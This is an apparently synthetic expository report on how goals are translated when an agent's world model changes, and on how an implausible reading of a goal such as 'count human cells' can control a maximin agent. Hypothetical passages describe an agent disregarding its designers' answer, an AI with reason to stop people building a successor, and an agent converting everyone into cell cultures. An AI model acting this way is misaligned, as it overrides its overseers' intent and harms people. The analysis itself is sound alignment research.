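# How one implausible reading of a goal can control a cautious agent

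## Why a goal can have several readings, and what caution is meant to do

An artificial agent chooses actions by predicting their results, which requires a description of the world. Its designers usually state its goal in the terms of that description, such as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms or a certain number of people alive. If the agent later adopts a better description that lacks those terms, somebody has to translate the goal. Often more than one translation fits every case the goal has covered. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has rules for acting under this kind of uncertainty. A cautious one, maximin, scores each action under every translation and judges it by its worst score. How safe maximin is depends on which translations are included.

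### World models, and goals that lose their terms

A world model is the agent's description of what exists and how it behaves, which the agent uses to predict the results of acts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that this description need not be complete. A model of the atmosphere, for example, captures what matters for a forecast and leaves out the rest, and different models may describe the same world at different levels of abstraction. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model more narrowly, as any approximation, with bounded error, of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that act a takes the world from state s to state s′.

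They also proved that an agent which does fairly well at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model, and that longer chains of sub-goals require a more accurate one. The theorem does not apply to agents that are good only at immediate effects. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that randomise and that observe only part of their surroundings. Designers should therefore expect an agent's world model to improve as they make the agent more capable. But the theorems concern better probabilities over a fixed list of states, and the trouble with goals starts when the list itself changes.

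The standard treatment of that trouble is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). It describes an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of holding a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent's model is replaced with one based on quantum physics, atoms are no longer fundamental and may not appear at all, so the old goal is undefined for every state of the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a world model.

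An agent with no way to translate its goal can behave oddly. The essay *ontology identification* describes an agent built to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent can only consider universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results. It accepts this explanation rather than concluding that carbon is really a nucleus with six protons, and then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the computer.

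Designers could try to avoid these problems by defining the goal over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because the builders care about changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what human values refer to, similarly argues that people want others to be happy, not merely to look happy, and that they may even care about things that don't exist, such as ghosts.

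### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc proposed a mechanical way to carry a goal from an old model, O₀, to a new one, O₁. He considered only finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states that the agent never observes directly. At each time step, the agent acts and the model moves to a new hidden state, which produces an observation. For each act x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. A single matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. Both models have the same possible acts and observations.

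De Blanc next looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is probabilistic, so it may match a new state to one old state with certainty or spread it over several. He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states, and to be close to a perfect one-to-one match whenever the models are nearly the same. To get this, he adds a second map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ though it need not be a true inverse, and requires that each model be able to approximate the other's predictions. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, we should get close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and translated states should lead to the same observations.

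To measure "close" he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they come apart. Written so that the sizes of the matrices agree, the quantity to minimise is

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The goal can be computed from φ and U, where U gives the utility of each old state. The utility of a new state is the average of U over the old states that φ matches it to, weighted by the probabilities in φ.

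De Blanc tested this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and found several local optima (maps that no small change improves). The best map matched each end to the same end of the old corridor, matched the squares next to the ends to the two old inner squares, and split the new middle square almost evenly between those inner squares (0.503 to 0.496). The translated goal gives the right end a utility of 1 and every other square 0, which is what most people would expect.

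This case is easy because the goal concerns a square that both models have and that the agent can recognise. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, but by his own figures the middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. If the agent's goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the middle square would have received about half the utility, only because the old model had no matching square.

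De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it works only for one class of models and is computationally intractable for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models run on different time steps, and when the models are continuous. He also doubts whether one should separate uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about which state the world is in.

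### Why matching predictions leaves several readings

The quantity de Blanc minimises does not include the utility function U. The method picks the map that predicts best, then uses it to translate the goal, whatever the result.

This can produce an exact tie. Suppose the old model contains two interchangeable hidden states, so that swapping their labels leaves every transition and observation probability unchanged. Suppose also that the goal assigns value to only one of them, as a person might value a real smile but not a fixed grin that looks the same. Swapping the two states in any map φ then gives a new map that scores exactly as well but transfers the utility to a different place, so predictive success can't be used to choose between the two maps.

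*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) addresses a version of the question of when translation is safe. It considers two agents that make identical predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. It proves that the first agent can be certain its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent uses to explain the link between the parts, if and only if the first agent's variable meets two conditions. The two parts must be statistically independent given the variable, and either part alone must be enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly qualifies, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it and distant chunks are otherwise unrelated. Translation might therefore be less of a problem for de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent than it seems.

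For most concepts the conditions hold only approximately, if at all, and the approximate guarantee is an average over the cases the agents expect to meet. Very rare kinds of cases barely affect that average, so the guarantee hardly constrains them, and translations of a goal tend to differ mainly in those cases.

The rest of this report uses the example of an agent told to protect people. Its first world model contains people as basic objects, but its new one represents them only as arrangements of cells. A reading is a candidate translation of the old goal into the new model's terms, and this agent has three. R1 counts living human bodies, R2 counts continuing human minds, and B counts all living human cells, including those in laboratory cultures. Almost nobody would say the designers meant B.

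Yet while every known human cell was in a person, B fitted the record as well as the others did. All three counts rose when an act saved someone's life and fell when an act killed someone. The agreement was never perfect, since a small graze lowers B and leaves R1 unchanged, but it held on the matter the designers cared about. Then, in 1951, doctors at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cancer cells from a patient, Henrietta Lacks, without her knowledge or consent. As *Who Can Use Your Cells or Tissues for Scientific Research?* recounts, these HeLa cells became a line that can survive and multiply outside the body for long periods, and they still carry genetic information specific to her. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* dates the modern age of cell culture from them. From then on, it was possible to raise the number of living human cells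 without helping anyone.

| What the agent finds | R1: bodies | R2: minds | B: cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy person | 1 | 1 | all the cells of the body |
| A living body whose mind has permanently ceased | 1 | 0 | all the cells of the body |
| A dish of HeLa cells | 0 | 0 | all the cells in the dish |

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a similar observation about language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his thought experiment, in which a translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. Both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit-part" fit the evidence, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. The agent's problem doesn't depend on that conclusion. There may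 well be a fact about what its designers meant, but the evidence up to 1951 would not have revealed it. The cases also differ because Quine's rabbit-parts are attached by definition, whereas cells can leave the body.

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, give a real example from medicine. Death once meant that the heart had stopped, which was easy to check and went along with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Heart surgery made it possible for a heart to stop without the other two following, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. The paper calls this kind of break model splintering, and Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote it, has written separately about rewards that split when a model is refined. The same problem arises in machine learning when two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training but different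 behaviour outside it, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity.

De Blanc's method would probably at least get rid of B in this example. A dish of cells does not talk or walk about, so the old state that best predicts the agent's observations of it is one with no person there. But the body without a mind resembles a sleeping person in some ways and a dead one in others, so the method would be liable to split it, like the middle square of the corridor, and that would settle a moral question by resemblance. More generally, *ontology identification* points out that anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities also decides whether a chimpanzee, for example, is one, perhaps without noticing.

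### Expected value and maximin

If the designers cannot choose a reading themselves and do not trust any such procedure to choose for them, they can give the agent several readings and a rule for acting on all of them. The readings that the rule takes into account form the candidate set, C. V(r, a) is the score that reading r gives to act a, once the world model has predicted the results of a. The agent's credence in a reading, c(r), is the probability it gives to that reading being the right one, and the credences over C add up to 1.

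Expected value averages an act's scores, weighted by credence, and chooses the act with the highest average:

EV(a) = Σ c(r) · V(r, a), summed over every r in C.

Maximin looks only at the lowest score an act gets from any reading, and chooses the act for which this is highest:

M(a) = min V(r, a), taken over every r in C.

The first formula takes credence into account, but maximin does not. Under maximin, every reading in the set counts equally, and readings outside it don't count at all. Both rules also assume that scores on different readings can be compared, which requires somebody to have decided, for example, how many cells are worth a mind.

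Economists have a similar rule, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maximin expected utility, which Hill (2018) describes in *Decision under Uncertainty*. It keeps the goal fixed and ranks each act f by its worst case over a set of probability distributions. This worst case is the minimum of EUₚ(f) over every distribution p in the set, where EUₚ(f) is the expected utility of f according to p. The agent told to protect people instead has a settled view of the facts and several versions of the goal, but the same reasons for caution apply.

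The first reason is ignorance. Hill's example has two urns of black and white balls. You have counted the balls in one and found that half are black, but you don't know the proportion in the other. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on, and no single probability for the second urn explains this preference. Defenders of the preference reply that a precise number would claim knowledge nobody has. A designer asked for a credence in R2 as against R1 is in much the same position, because it is hard to say what observation would make it 0.6 rather than 0.4.

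The second reason is that maximin guarantees a minimum score. If the candidate set includes the reading the designers meant, the chosen act scores at least M(a) on it, and no other act has a higher minimum score across the set. The designers don't have to say which reading they meant. Inverse reward design, a method that treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, has been paired with cautious planning for much the same purpose.

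John Rawls gave the best-known philosophical defence of maximin, for people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought the rule rational only under three conditions: there is little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the cautious choice is one you can live with and you care little about gaining more, and the alternatives have outcomes you could not accept. He later said that the last two matter most. With only R1 and R2 in the set, the agent may well meet both, because ordinary rescue and medical care do well on either reading, while an agent that acted only on R1 might keep bodies alive with no regard for their minds.

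The economist John Harsanyi rejected the rule even for Rawls's case. He argued that if you have no idea which possibility is likelier, you should treat them as equally likely and maximise the average. Hill reports another objection, which applies more directly to readings. If the set for the unknown urn contains every possible mix of balls, an agent using maximin would rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball in a hundred, because the unknown urn might contain none. A narrower set removes that preference. Between two agents with the same utility function, the one whose set contains the other's is more averse to uncertainty, so choosing what goes into the set also means choosing how cautious to be. The guarantee covers only the readings in the set, so a designer anxious not to leave out the right one has a motive to make the set large and let in B as well.

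## Worked calculations: when one reading decides a maximin choice

Suppose the agent told to protect people can spend its budget on either treating the sick or growing cell cultures. Some of the cultures will go to medical research, which will help patients a little. The designers have somehow put the scores of all three readings on a common scale, where higher is better.

| Act | R1: bodies | R2: minds | B: cells | Worst score | Worst score without B |
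|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the sick | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Grow cell cultures | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Under maximin, the agent chooses the cultures because their worst score is 2 and treatment's is 1. If the designers remove B from the candidate set, the agent chooses treatment, because its worst score is then 8 and the cultures' is 3. A controlling reading is one whose removal would change the act chosen, so B is a controlling reading. R1 and R2 are not, because the cultures still win by 2 to 1 if either is removed. By choosing the cultures, the agent gains one point on B but gives up seven on R1 and five on R2.

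The maximin calculation does not use the agent's credence in B. Suppose that credence is one in a thousand, with the rest split evenly between R1 and R2. Treatment then has an expected value of 8.99, compared with 3.00 for the cultures, and these figures barely change if the credence is one in a billion. Maximin picks the cultures in both cases. Credence can matter only if it is zero and the designers exclude readings with zero credence. *Be Considerate* (2021) adjusts an agent's reward to account for the agent's effects on others, and its worst-case version works the same way. The adjustment depends on the lowest value that any candidate value function gives to the final state, and a function is a candidate if its probability is above zero, however small.

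### The odds that maximin acts on

An expected-value chooser with the right credences would make the same choice as maximin. One way to find those credences is to treat the choice as a game, as *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) does for decisions in general. A Decision Maker picks an act, Nature picks a state of the world without knowing the act, and Nature gains whatever the Decision Maker loses. Both may randomise. In the agent's case, Nature picks a reading and tries to keep the agent's score low.

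Suppose Nature picks R1, R2 and B with probabilities p, q and b. Treatment then scores 10p + 8q + b on average. The cultures score 3p + 3q + 2b, which equals 3 − b because the probabilities add up to 1. So the cultures always average at least 2, and exactly 2 only when b = 1. The best average score open to the agent is therefore lowest when Nature picks B every time. Statisticians call the probabilities that minimise this score the least favourable prior.

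A theorem in the University of Washington's *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* connects this prior to the worst-case rule. The notes state it for losses, but it can be restated for scores. If an act has the highest average score under some set of weights, and that average equals the act's worst score, then the act is a maximin choice and the weights are least favourable. The act is maximin because no act's worst score can exceed its average under those weights, and no act's average can exceed the best act's. Growing cultures meets the condition with all the weight on B, where its average and worst score are both 2.

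An expected-value chooser would choose the cultures only if it were fairly close to certain of B. Treatment's expected value exceeds that of the cultures by 7p + 5q − b. If all the remaining credence is on R2, the cultures are the better choice only when b is more than 5/6. If it is all on R1, b has to be more than 7/8. A maximin agent that gives B one chance in a billion therefore makes a choice that an expected-value chooser would make only if it were more than 83% sure of B.

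Grünwald and Dawid show that, under broad conditions, the worst-case act is the best act against the distribution with the highest "generalised entropy". A distribution's generalised entropy is the smallest expected loss that somebody who knew the distribution could achieve. For one standard loss function this is ordinary entropy, and the distribution that maximises it is as noncommittal as the known facts allow. With the scores in the table, however, the maximising distribution is completely certain that the designers meant cells. The agent therefore acts as if it were sure of that reading, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that worst-case rules are a modest response to ignorance.

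The least favourable prior does not always put all its weight on one reading. In an example from the University of Washington notes, someone draws a ball from one of two urns and must say which urn it came from. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. The loss is 10 for wrongly naming urn 2 and 6 for wrongly naming urn 1. The best rule without randomisation names urn 1 only if the ball is green, and its expected loss is 3 in the worse case. Also naming urn 1 with probability 9/22 when the ball is blue lowers the expected loss to 24/11, or about 2.18, whichever urn it was. The least favourable prior gives urn 1 a weight of 6/11 and urn 2 a weight of 5/11.

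Randomising can reduce B's influence in the same way. If the cultures scored 2 on R1, 2 on R2 and 9 on B, an agent tossing a fair coin between the two acts would expect 6, 5 and 5. Its worst expected score would be 5, which is higher than the worst score of either act alone. The least favourable weights would then be 4/7 on R2 and 3/7 on B, but those weights still come entirely from the scores. With the original scores, a coin toss doesn't help, because any chance of treatment lowers the expected score on B below 2.

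### Changing B's zero point and unit

A reading's preferences among acts, and among gambles over their results, do not fix the zero point or unit of its scores. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Nobody who held B would care whether the designers counted cells in billions or in hundreds of millions.

Yet the choice depends on it. If B's scores are multiplied by ten, treatment scores 10 on B and the cultures score 20. Treatment's worst score is then 8, from R2, and the cultures' is 3, so treatment wins. Adding ten to both of B's scores has the same effect, and any factor above 3 or addition above 2 is enough. Somewhat perversely, B loses its control when its scores rise, because maximin compares only each option's lowest score.

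Subtracting 100 from both of R1's scores has the opposite effect. R1 alone then determines the choice, because its new scores, −90 and −97, are lower than any other score in the table. Puppe and Schlag (2006) note in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* that when every payoff in one state is lower than every payoff in the others, maximin compares acts by that state alone. B is in that position in the original table, where its scores are 1 and 2 and the lowest score elsewhere is 3.

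An example from Puppe and Schlag undercuts the usual defence of maximin here. In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor derived maximin from a list of axioms. Only one of them, symmetry, involves comparing payoffs across states. It requires that the labels of states make no difference. If the ranges of payoffs don't overlap, symmetry has no effect, and a rule that ignores the bad state and applies maximin to the good ones satisfies all the same axioms. So the axioms support obeying B no more than ignoring it. This argument requires every possible score on B, not just those in the table, to be lower than every possible score on R1 and R2, and a big enough vat of cells would presumably break that condition. Puppe and Schlag prove that once the ranges overlap, maximin is again the only rule that satisfies Milnor's axioms and one further axiom.

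Milnor also considered an axiom that adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state should not change the choice, which rules out any dependence on that state's zero point. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, calls it column linearity. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call it "bonus invariance", because a bonus you get whatever you do shouldn't affect what you do. Maximin violates the axiom and expected value satisfies it, though changing a reading's unit can still alter an expected-value choice.

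Column linearity has its own drawback. Milnor proved that, combined with symmetry, a consistent ranking of acts and a basic dominance condition, it leaves only the rule that gives every state equal weight. With three readings, that rule favours treatment by an average of 6.33 to 2.67. But its choice depends on how finely the readings are divided. If the designers listed B as thirteen slight variants with the same scores, the rule would favour the cultures by a total of 32 to 31. Maximin's choice would stay the same, because duplicating a reading never changes an act's minimum score.

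Using regret also removes the dependence on the zero point. An act's regret on a reading is the gap between its score and the best score any available act gets on that reading. The minimax regret rule picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to agents whose reward functions are only partly specified. They prefer it to maximin because it penalises a policy on a reward function only if some other policy does better on that function. Under this rule, B no longer controls the agent's choice in the original table, where treatment's largest regret is 1 and the cultures' is 7. The rule still depends on the units, however.

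| B's scores (treatment, cultures) | Worst scores | Maximin picks | Largest regrets | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | cultures | 1 and 7 | treatment |
| Times ten (10, 20) | 8 and 3 | treatment | 10 and 7 | cultures |
| Plus ten (11, 12) | 8 and 3 | treatment | 1 and 7 | treatment |

Multiplying B's scores by ten reverses the choice under each rule, in opposite directions. So a designer has to settle which rule the agent uses before choosing large or small units to protect it from B.

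People who build worst-case methods have to choose a zero point for rewards. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) concluded that rewards need a reference point, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) sets one by convention. The 2026 method, which learns from human preferences, obtains several reward estimates for each response to a prompt. It shifts each estimate by an average over data not used to produce that estimate, so that the typical response to the prompt gets roughly zero, before taking the lowest. Moving an estimate's zero would not change how it ranks responses, but a different convention could change the minimum and therefore the policy.

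### The conditions for control

Suppose treatment is the maximin choice without B. Ignoring ties, B takes control exactly when some other act's lowest score, counting B, is higher than treatment's score on B. The cultures pass this test because they score 3, 3 and 2, while treatment scores 1 on B. Their worst score is therefore higher than treatment's. If no act passed, none could have a higher worst score than treatment, because each would either score no higher than treatment on B or score too low on another reading.

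B must therefore give the previous winner a low score and rank some other act above it. A reading that ranks the same act first as R1 and R2 do can lower every act's worst-case score without changing the choice.

How much the agent gives up depends on how hard B is to satisfy. A third act might be to treat most of the sick and grow a few dishes of cells on the side, scoring 9 on R1, 7 on R2 and 3 on B. Its worst score is 3, so maximin picks it. B still controls the choice, since maximin would pick treatment alone without B, but the agent now loses only one point on each of the other readings. The loss is large when every act that does better on B does badly by people.

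A reading that gives every act the same score can produce a tie. Suppose the candidate set includes a reading on which "people" means those who were alive when the designers wrote the goal, all of whom have since died. Both acts score 0 on this reading, and that is the worst score for each, so maximin ranks them equally even though their scores differ on R1, R2 and B.

To exclude this, Maskin proposes that adding states in which all the acts do equally well should not change the choice. Ordinary maximin fails this condition. Lexicographic maximin, which breaks a tie between worst scores by comparing the next worst, satisfies it. But under that rule B decides the choice again, because after the tie at 0, the next scores are 1 for treatment and 2 for the cultures.

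Ties can also arise when no single reading is indifferent. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers a system that must choose a good response from several candidates. Rewards are 1 or 0, and the training data leave several reward functions possible. On a prompt that the data did not cover, one of these functions may give two responses rewards of 1 and 0, while another gives them 0 and 1. The minimum is 0 for both responses, so the worst-case rule can't pick out the good one.

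Adding a reading to the set can never raise an act's worst score. The new worst score is the lower of the old one and the score on the added reading:

M_new(a) = min(M_old(a), V(r, a)).

The highest worst-case score available therefore falls or stays the same as the set of readings grows. Adding B cuts it from 8 to 2. A designer who includes more readings for safety gets a minimum score that holds across more of them, but that minimum may be lower.

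The choice itself can move either way. Suppose the designers add a fourth reading, which counts only patients cured this year and scores treatment at 5 and the cultures at 0. Treatment's worst score is still 1, but the cultures' worst score drops to 0, so the agent goes back to treating the sick. The fourth reading now controls the choice. B still gives treatment its worst score, but removing B would no longer change what the agent chooses.

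### Measuring every reading from the status quo

A researcher on an alignment research forum has suggested using this rule to build an AI that has little impact on the world. The researcher calls the rule minimax, but it is maximin applied to each policy's expected utilities under a set of possible utility functions. The expectations take account of observations the AI can use to identify which universe it is in. Without these observations, the AI might sacrifice one utility function in the actual world because gains for the same function in another possible world would offset the loss.

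Many utility functions can represent the same preferences, so the proposal fixes the zero point by setting each function to 0 at the expected status quo, meaning what would happen if the AI shut down at once. Shutting down therefore guarantees a score of 0, and the AI will do something else only if no function in the set gives that action a negative expected score. The drawback is that the AI will simply shut down if every other action has a negative expected score under at least one function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows more generally that no policy does well in the worst case over a large enough set of reward functions.

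A commenter on the proposal worried that if one utility function had an offset that put its scores well below the rest, the AI would give the other functions no attention or resources. The reply was that setting every function to 0 at the status quo mostly prevents this, but that one function might be much harder than the others to raise above 0 and would therefore draw more resources.

Suppose the agent has ten hours. Each hour of treatment adds nine points to R1 and R2, and each hour in the laboratory adds one point to B. To make its lowest score as high as possible, the agent evens out the scores, spending one hour on treatment and nine in the laboratory, and ends with 9 points on every reading. If an hour in the laboratory added nine points to B, the agent would divide its time equally and score 45 on every reading.

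A common zero point also leaves the units unspecified. Suppose the scores in the first table are already gains over shutting down. Then B controls the choice as before, and multiplying its scores by ten still makes the agent choose treatment. The guarantee holds throughout, since growing cultures scores no lower than shutting down on any reading, but it doesn't protect the patients the agent could have treated. If treatment destroyed slightly more cells than it saved, its score on B would be negative in any unit, and the agent would rather shut down than treat anyone.

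The same commenter argued that if one utility function in the set is wrong, and the AI predicts that people will notice and build a successor without that function, the AI has a reason to stop them. The reply again relied on setting the zero point at the status quo. The status quo already includes people designing later AIs, so the AI would not make the outcome worse by a successor's values than it would have been anyway, as long as those values are in its set.

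Evidence about which utility function is right might reduce B's influence, and the proposal includes a version of the rule that uses such evidence. Its toy example has two utility functions and three outcomes, which score 5 and 0, 0 and 5, and 3 and 3 under the two functions. Before choosing, the AI sees a signal that points to the right function with probability 0.75. Following the signal gives an expected score of 3.75 whichever function is right, which beats the safe 3, so maximin follows it without needing any prior credences. One difficulty noted in the proposal is that the AI can learn nothing from later observations if its initial observations already determine them.

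The agent told to protect people does worse. Suppose it can ask the designers what they meant, and their answer is right 99 times in 100, whichever reading is correct. If it treats the sick when they answer "people" and grows cultures when they answer "cells", its expected scores are 9.93 on R1, 7.95 on R2 and 1.99 on B. Growing cultures without asking scores 3, 3 and 2. No act scores more than 2 on B, so any chance of a wrong answer lowers the expected score on that reading. A maximin agent therefore disregards the designers' answer and grows cultures, because its lowest score is then 2 instead of 1.99.

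## Philosophical argument: how this compares with fanaticism under expected value

When scores are modest, B has little effect on an agent that maximises expected value. The agent treats the sick unless it is fairly sure that the designers meant cells. But the rule multiplies credence by score, and nothing so far limits the score. Suppose the agent could also turn everything within reach, including people, into cell cultures. Nobody would be left, so this third act scores 0 on R1 and R2, but 1,000,000 on B. The expected values below are calculated with the credence not given to B split equally between R1 and R2.

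| Act | R1 | R2 | B | Expected value, credence in B 0.001 | Expected value, credence in B one in a million | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the sick | 10 | 8 | 1 | 8.99 | 9.00 | 1 |
| Grow cell cultures | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Convert everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

With a credence of 0.001 in B, an expected-value agent converts everything, although it is 99.9% sure that this achieves nothing the designers wanted. With a credence of one in a million, it treats the sick. It switches at about nine in a million, and a larger score on B would lower this threshold. A maximin agent that cannot randomise grows the modest cultures at both credences, because converting everything has a worst score of 0.

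### The case for accepting fanaticism

Philosophers call the expected-value agent's behaviour fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it as the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that a gamble paying V with probability ε and otherwise nothing is better than getting v for certain.

Wilkinson's example is a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bed nets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, or fund speculative physics, which has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy lives exist in the far future. Expected value favours the physics even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this verdict is wrong but doesn't trust it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint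 evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

The simplest argument for fanaticism starts with saving one life for certain, then swaps this for a 0.999999 chance of saving ten billion, which looks like an improvement. Each further swap multiplies the chance by 0.999999 again in return for a vastly larger number of lives. After about 13.8 million swaps, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a million. If every swap was an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who wants to block the argument at one of the swaps has to say that, at some point, no number of lives, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in the chance of saving them. Wilkinson admits that this may seem easier to accept than fanaticism.

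He therefore adds a dilemma. It seems that multiplying all the payoffs in two gambles by the same positive number shouldn't change which is better. People who reject fanaticism can give up this principle, or they can keep it and accept the equally strange conclusion that an astronomical benefit at some probability is no better than a minute benefit at a slightly higher one. The two probabilities can be as close together as you like.

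His last two arguments involve facts that nobody can change. Suppose you prefer saving one life for sure to a one-in-a-million chance of saving a huge number. The total value of the world also includes everything that happened in ancient Egypt, which you can't change and don't fully know. If your uncertainty about that value is wide enough and the prize is large enough, the risky option gives you at least as good a chance as the safe one of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some totals. You should then take the risky option under even a very weak principle of rationality. A heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution with a scale of a million lives is wide enough in this case. Your uncertainty about Egypt would therefore reverse your choice. Worse, you could know in advance that historical research would make you switch back, whatever you found.

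These are good arguments against simply declaring that tiny probabilities don't count, as some philosophers do. But they assume that we know how valuable each outcome is and are unsure only which will happen, whereas our agent is unsure what is valuable. Wilkinson's arguments bear on what it should do once somebody has put 1,000,000 in B's column, but they give no reason to put it there.

### Fanaticism about moral theories

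People who are unsure which moral theory is right have a problem closer to the agent's. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness where the theories allow it. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Replacing the theories with readings of the goal gives the expected-value rule.

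In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, which gives the lie a score of +9.99. He has a 1% credence in an absolutist theory that never permits lying, which is naturally represented as a score of minus infinity. The average weighted by his credences is then also minus infinity, so Doug must let ten people die because of a theory he thinks is almost certainly false.

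Doug can't avoid this problem by setting his credence in absolutism to zero. MacAskill and his co-authors point out that no possible evidence could then change his mind, but we can easily imagine evidence that should, such as all his intellectual peers becoming absolutists after long reflection. He should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, which gives both options an expected score of minus infinity. If he also has some credence in theories with infinitely good options, the expected scores become undefined, so he can't use the rule to choose.

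Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem. For example, there might be an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers. A solution for factual uncertainty will probably work for moral uncertainty too, though they think nobody has found a wholly satisfactory one yet. This is a fair defence against the charge that moral uncertainty is especially troublesome, but it doesn't help anyone who has to build an agent now.

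They also suggest that Doug's result depends on how he compares the theories. If utilitarianism and absolutism agree on the value of a life, the lie is infinitely worse on absolutism than letting people die is on utilitarianism. If they instead agree on how bad a lie is, saving the ten outweighs the lie 99 times over on utilitarianism, while on absolutism lives only break ties between options with the same number of lies. Doug should then lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is more than a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

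The designers face the same choice when they set B's unit. If all the cells of one healthy person are worth one point, a score of 1,000,000 requires as many cells as a million people have. If each cell is worth one point, a dish of cells in a laboratory might be enough.

Finite values are enough to produce fanaticism under expected value. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) gives an example in which a moderate theory scores two options 10 and 5, and a fanatical theory scores them 5 and 1,000,000. With a credence of just 0.00001 in the fanatical theory, the second option has the higher expected score, about 15 to 10.

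Baker also explains why such theories are hard to dismiss. For any moral theory, there is an amplified version that ranks every option the same way and for the same reasons, but multiplies the stakes. Since the two agree on every verdict, we can't tell which is right by judging their verdicts. Readings can be amplified too, and B multiplied by a million fits the designers' past instructions exactly as well as B does.

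### How far maximin is the mirror image

Maximin can be described as having the same fault as averaging in reverse, since it can be controlled by very low scores rather than very high ones. A result in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) supports this description. The paper calls a rule k-fanatical if, for any initial set of theories and options, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most k that settle the ranking of the options by themselves, against the ranking the original theories would give. A rule is "Pascalian" if this holds for every k, however small. The paper proves that both averaging and maximin are Pascalian.

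Szabo and his co-authors give the example of a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The robot has 0.99 credence in utilitarianism, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 0.01 credence in a version of deontology, which scores them −10,000 and −1,000. Averaging the scores by credence sends the robot right, and so does maximin, which picks the room whose lowest score is higher. They then consider an "optimistic" deontology that scores the rooms 1,000 and 2,000. Averaging still sends the robot right, by 18.02 to 9.01, but maximin sends it left because each room's lowest score is now the utilitarian one. A theory with little credence therefore needs high stakes to control the average and low scores to control maximin.

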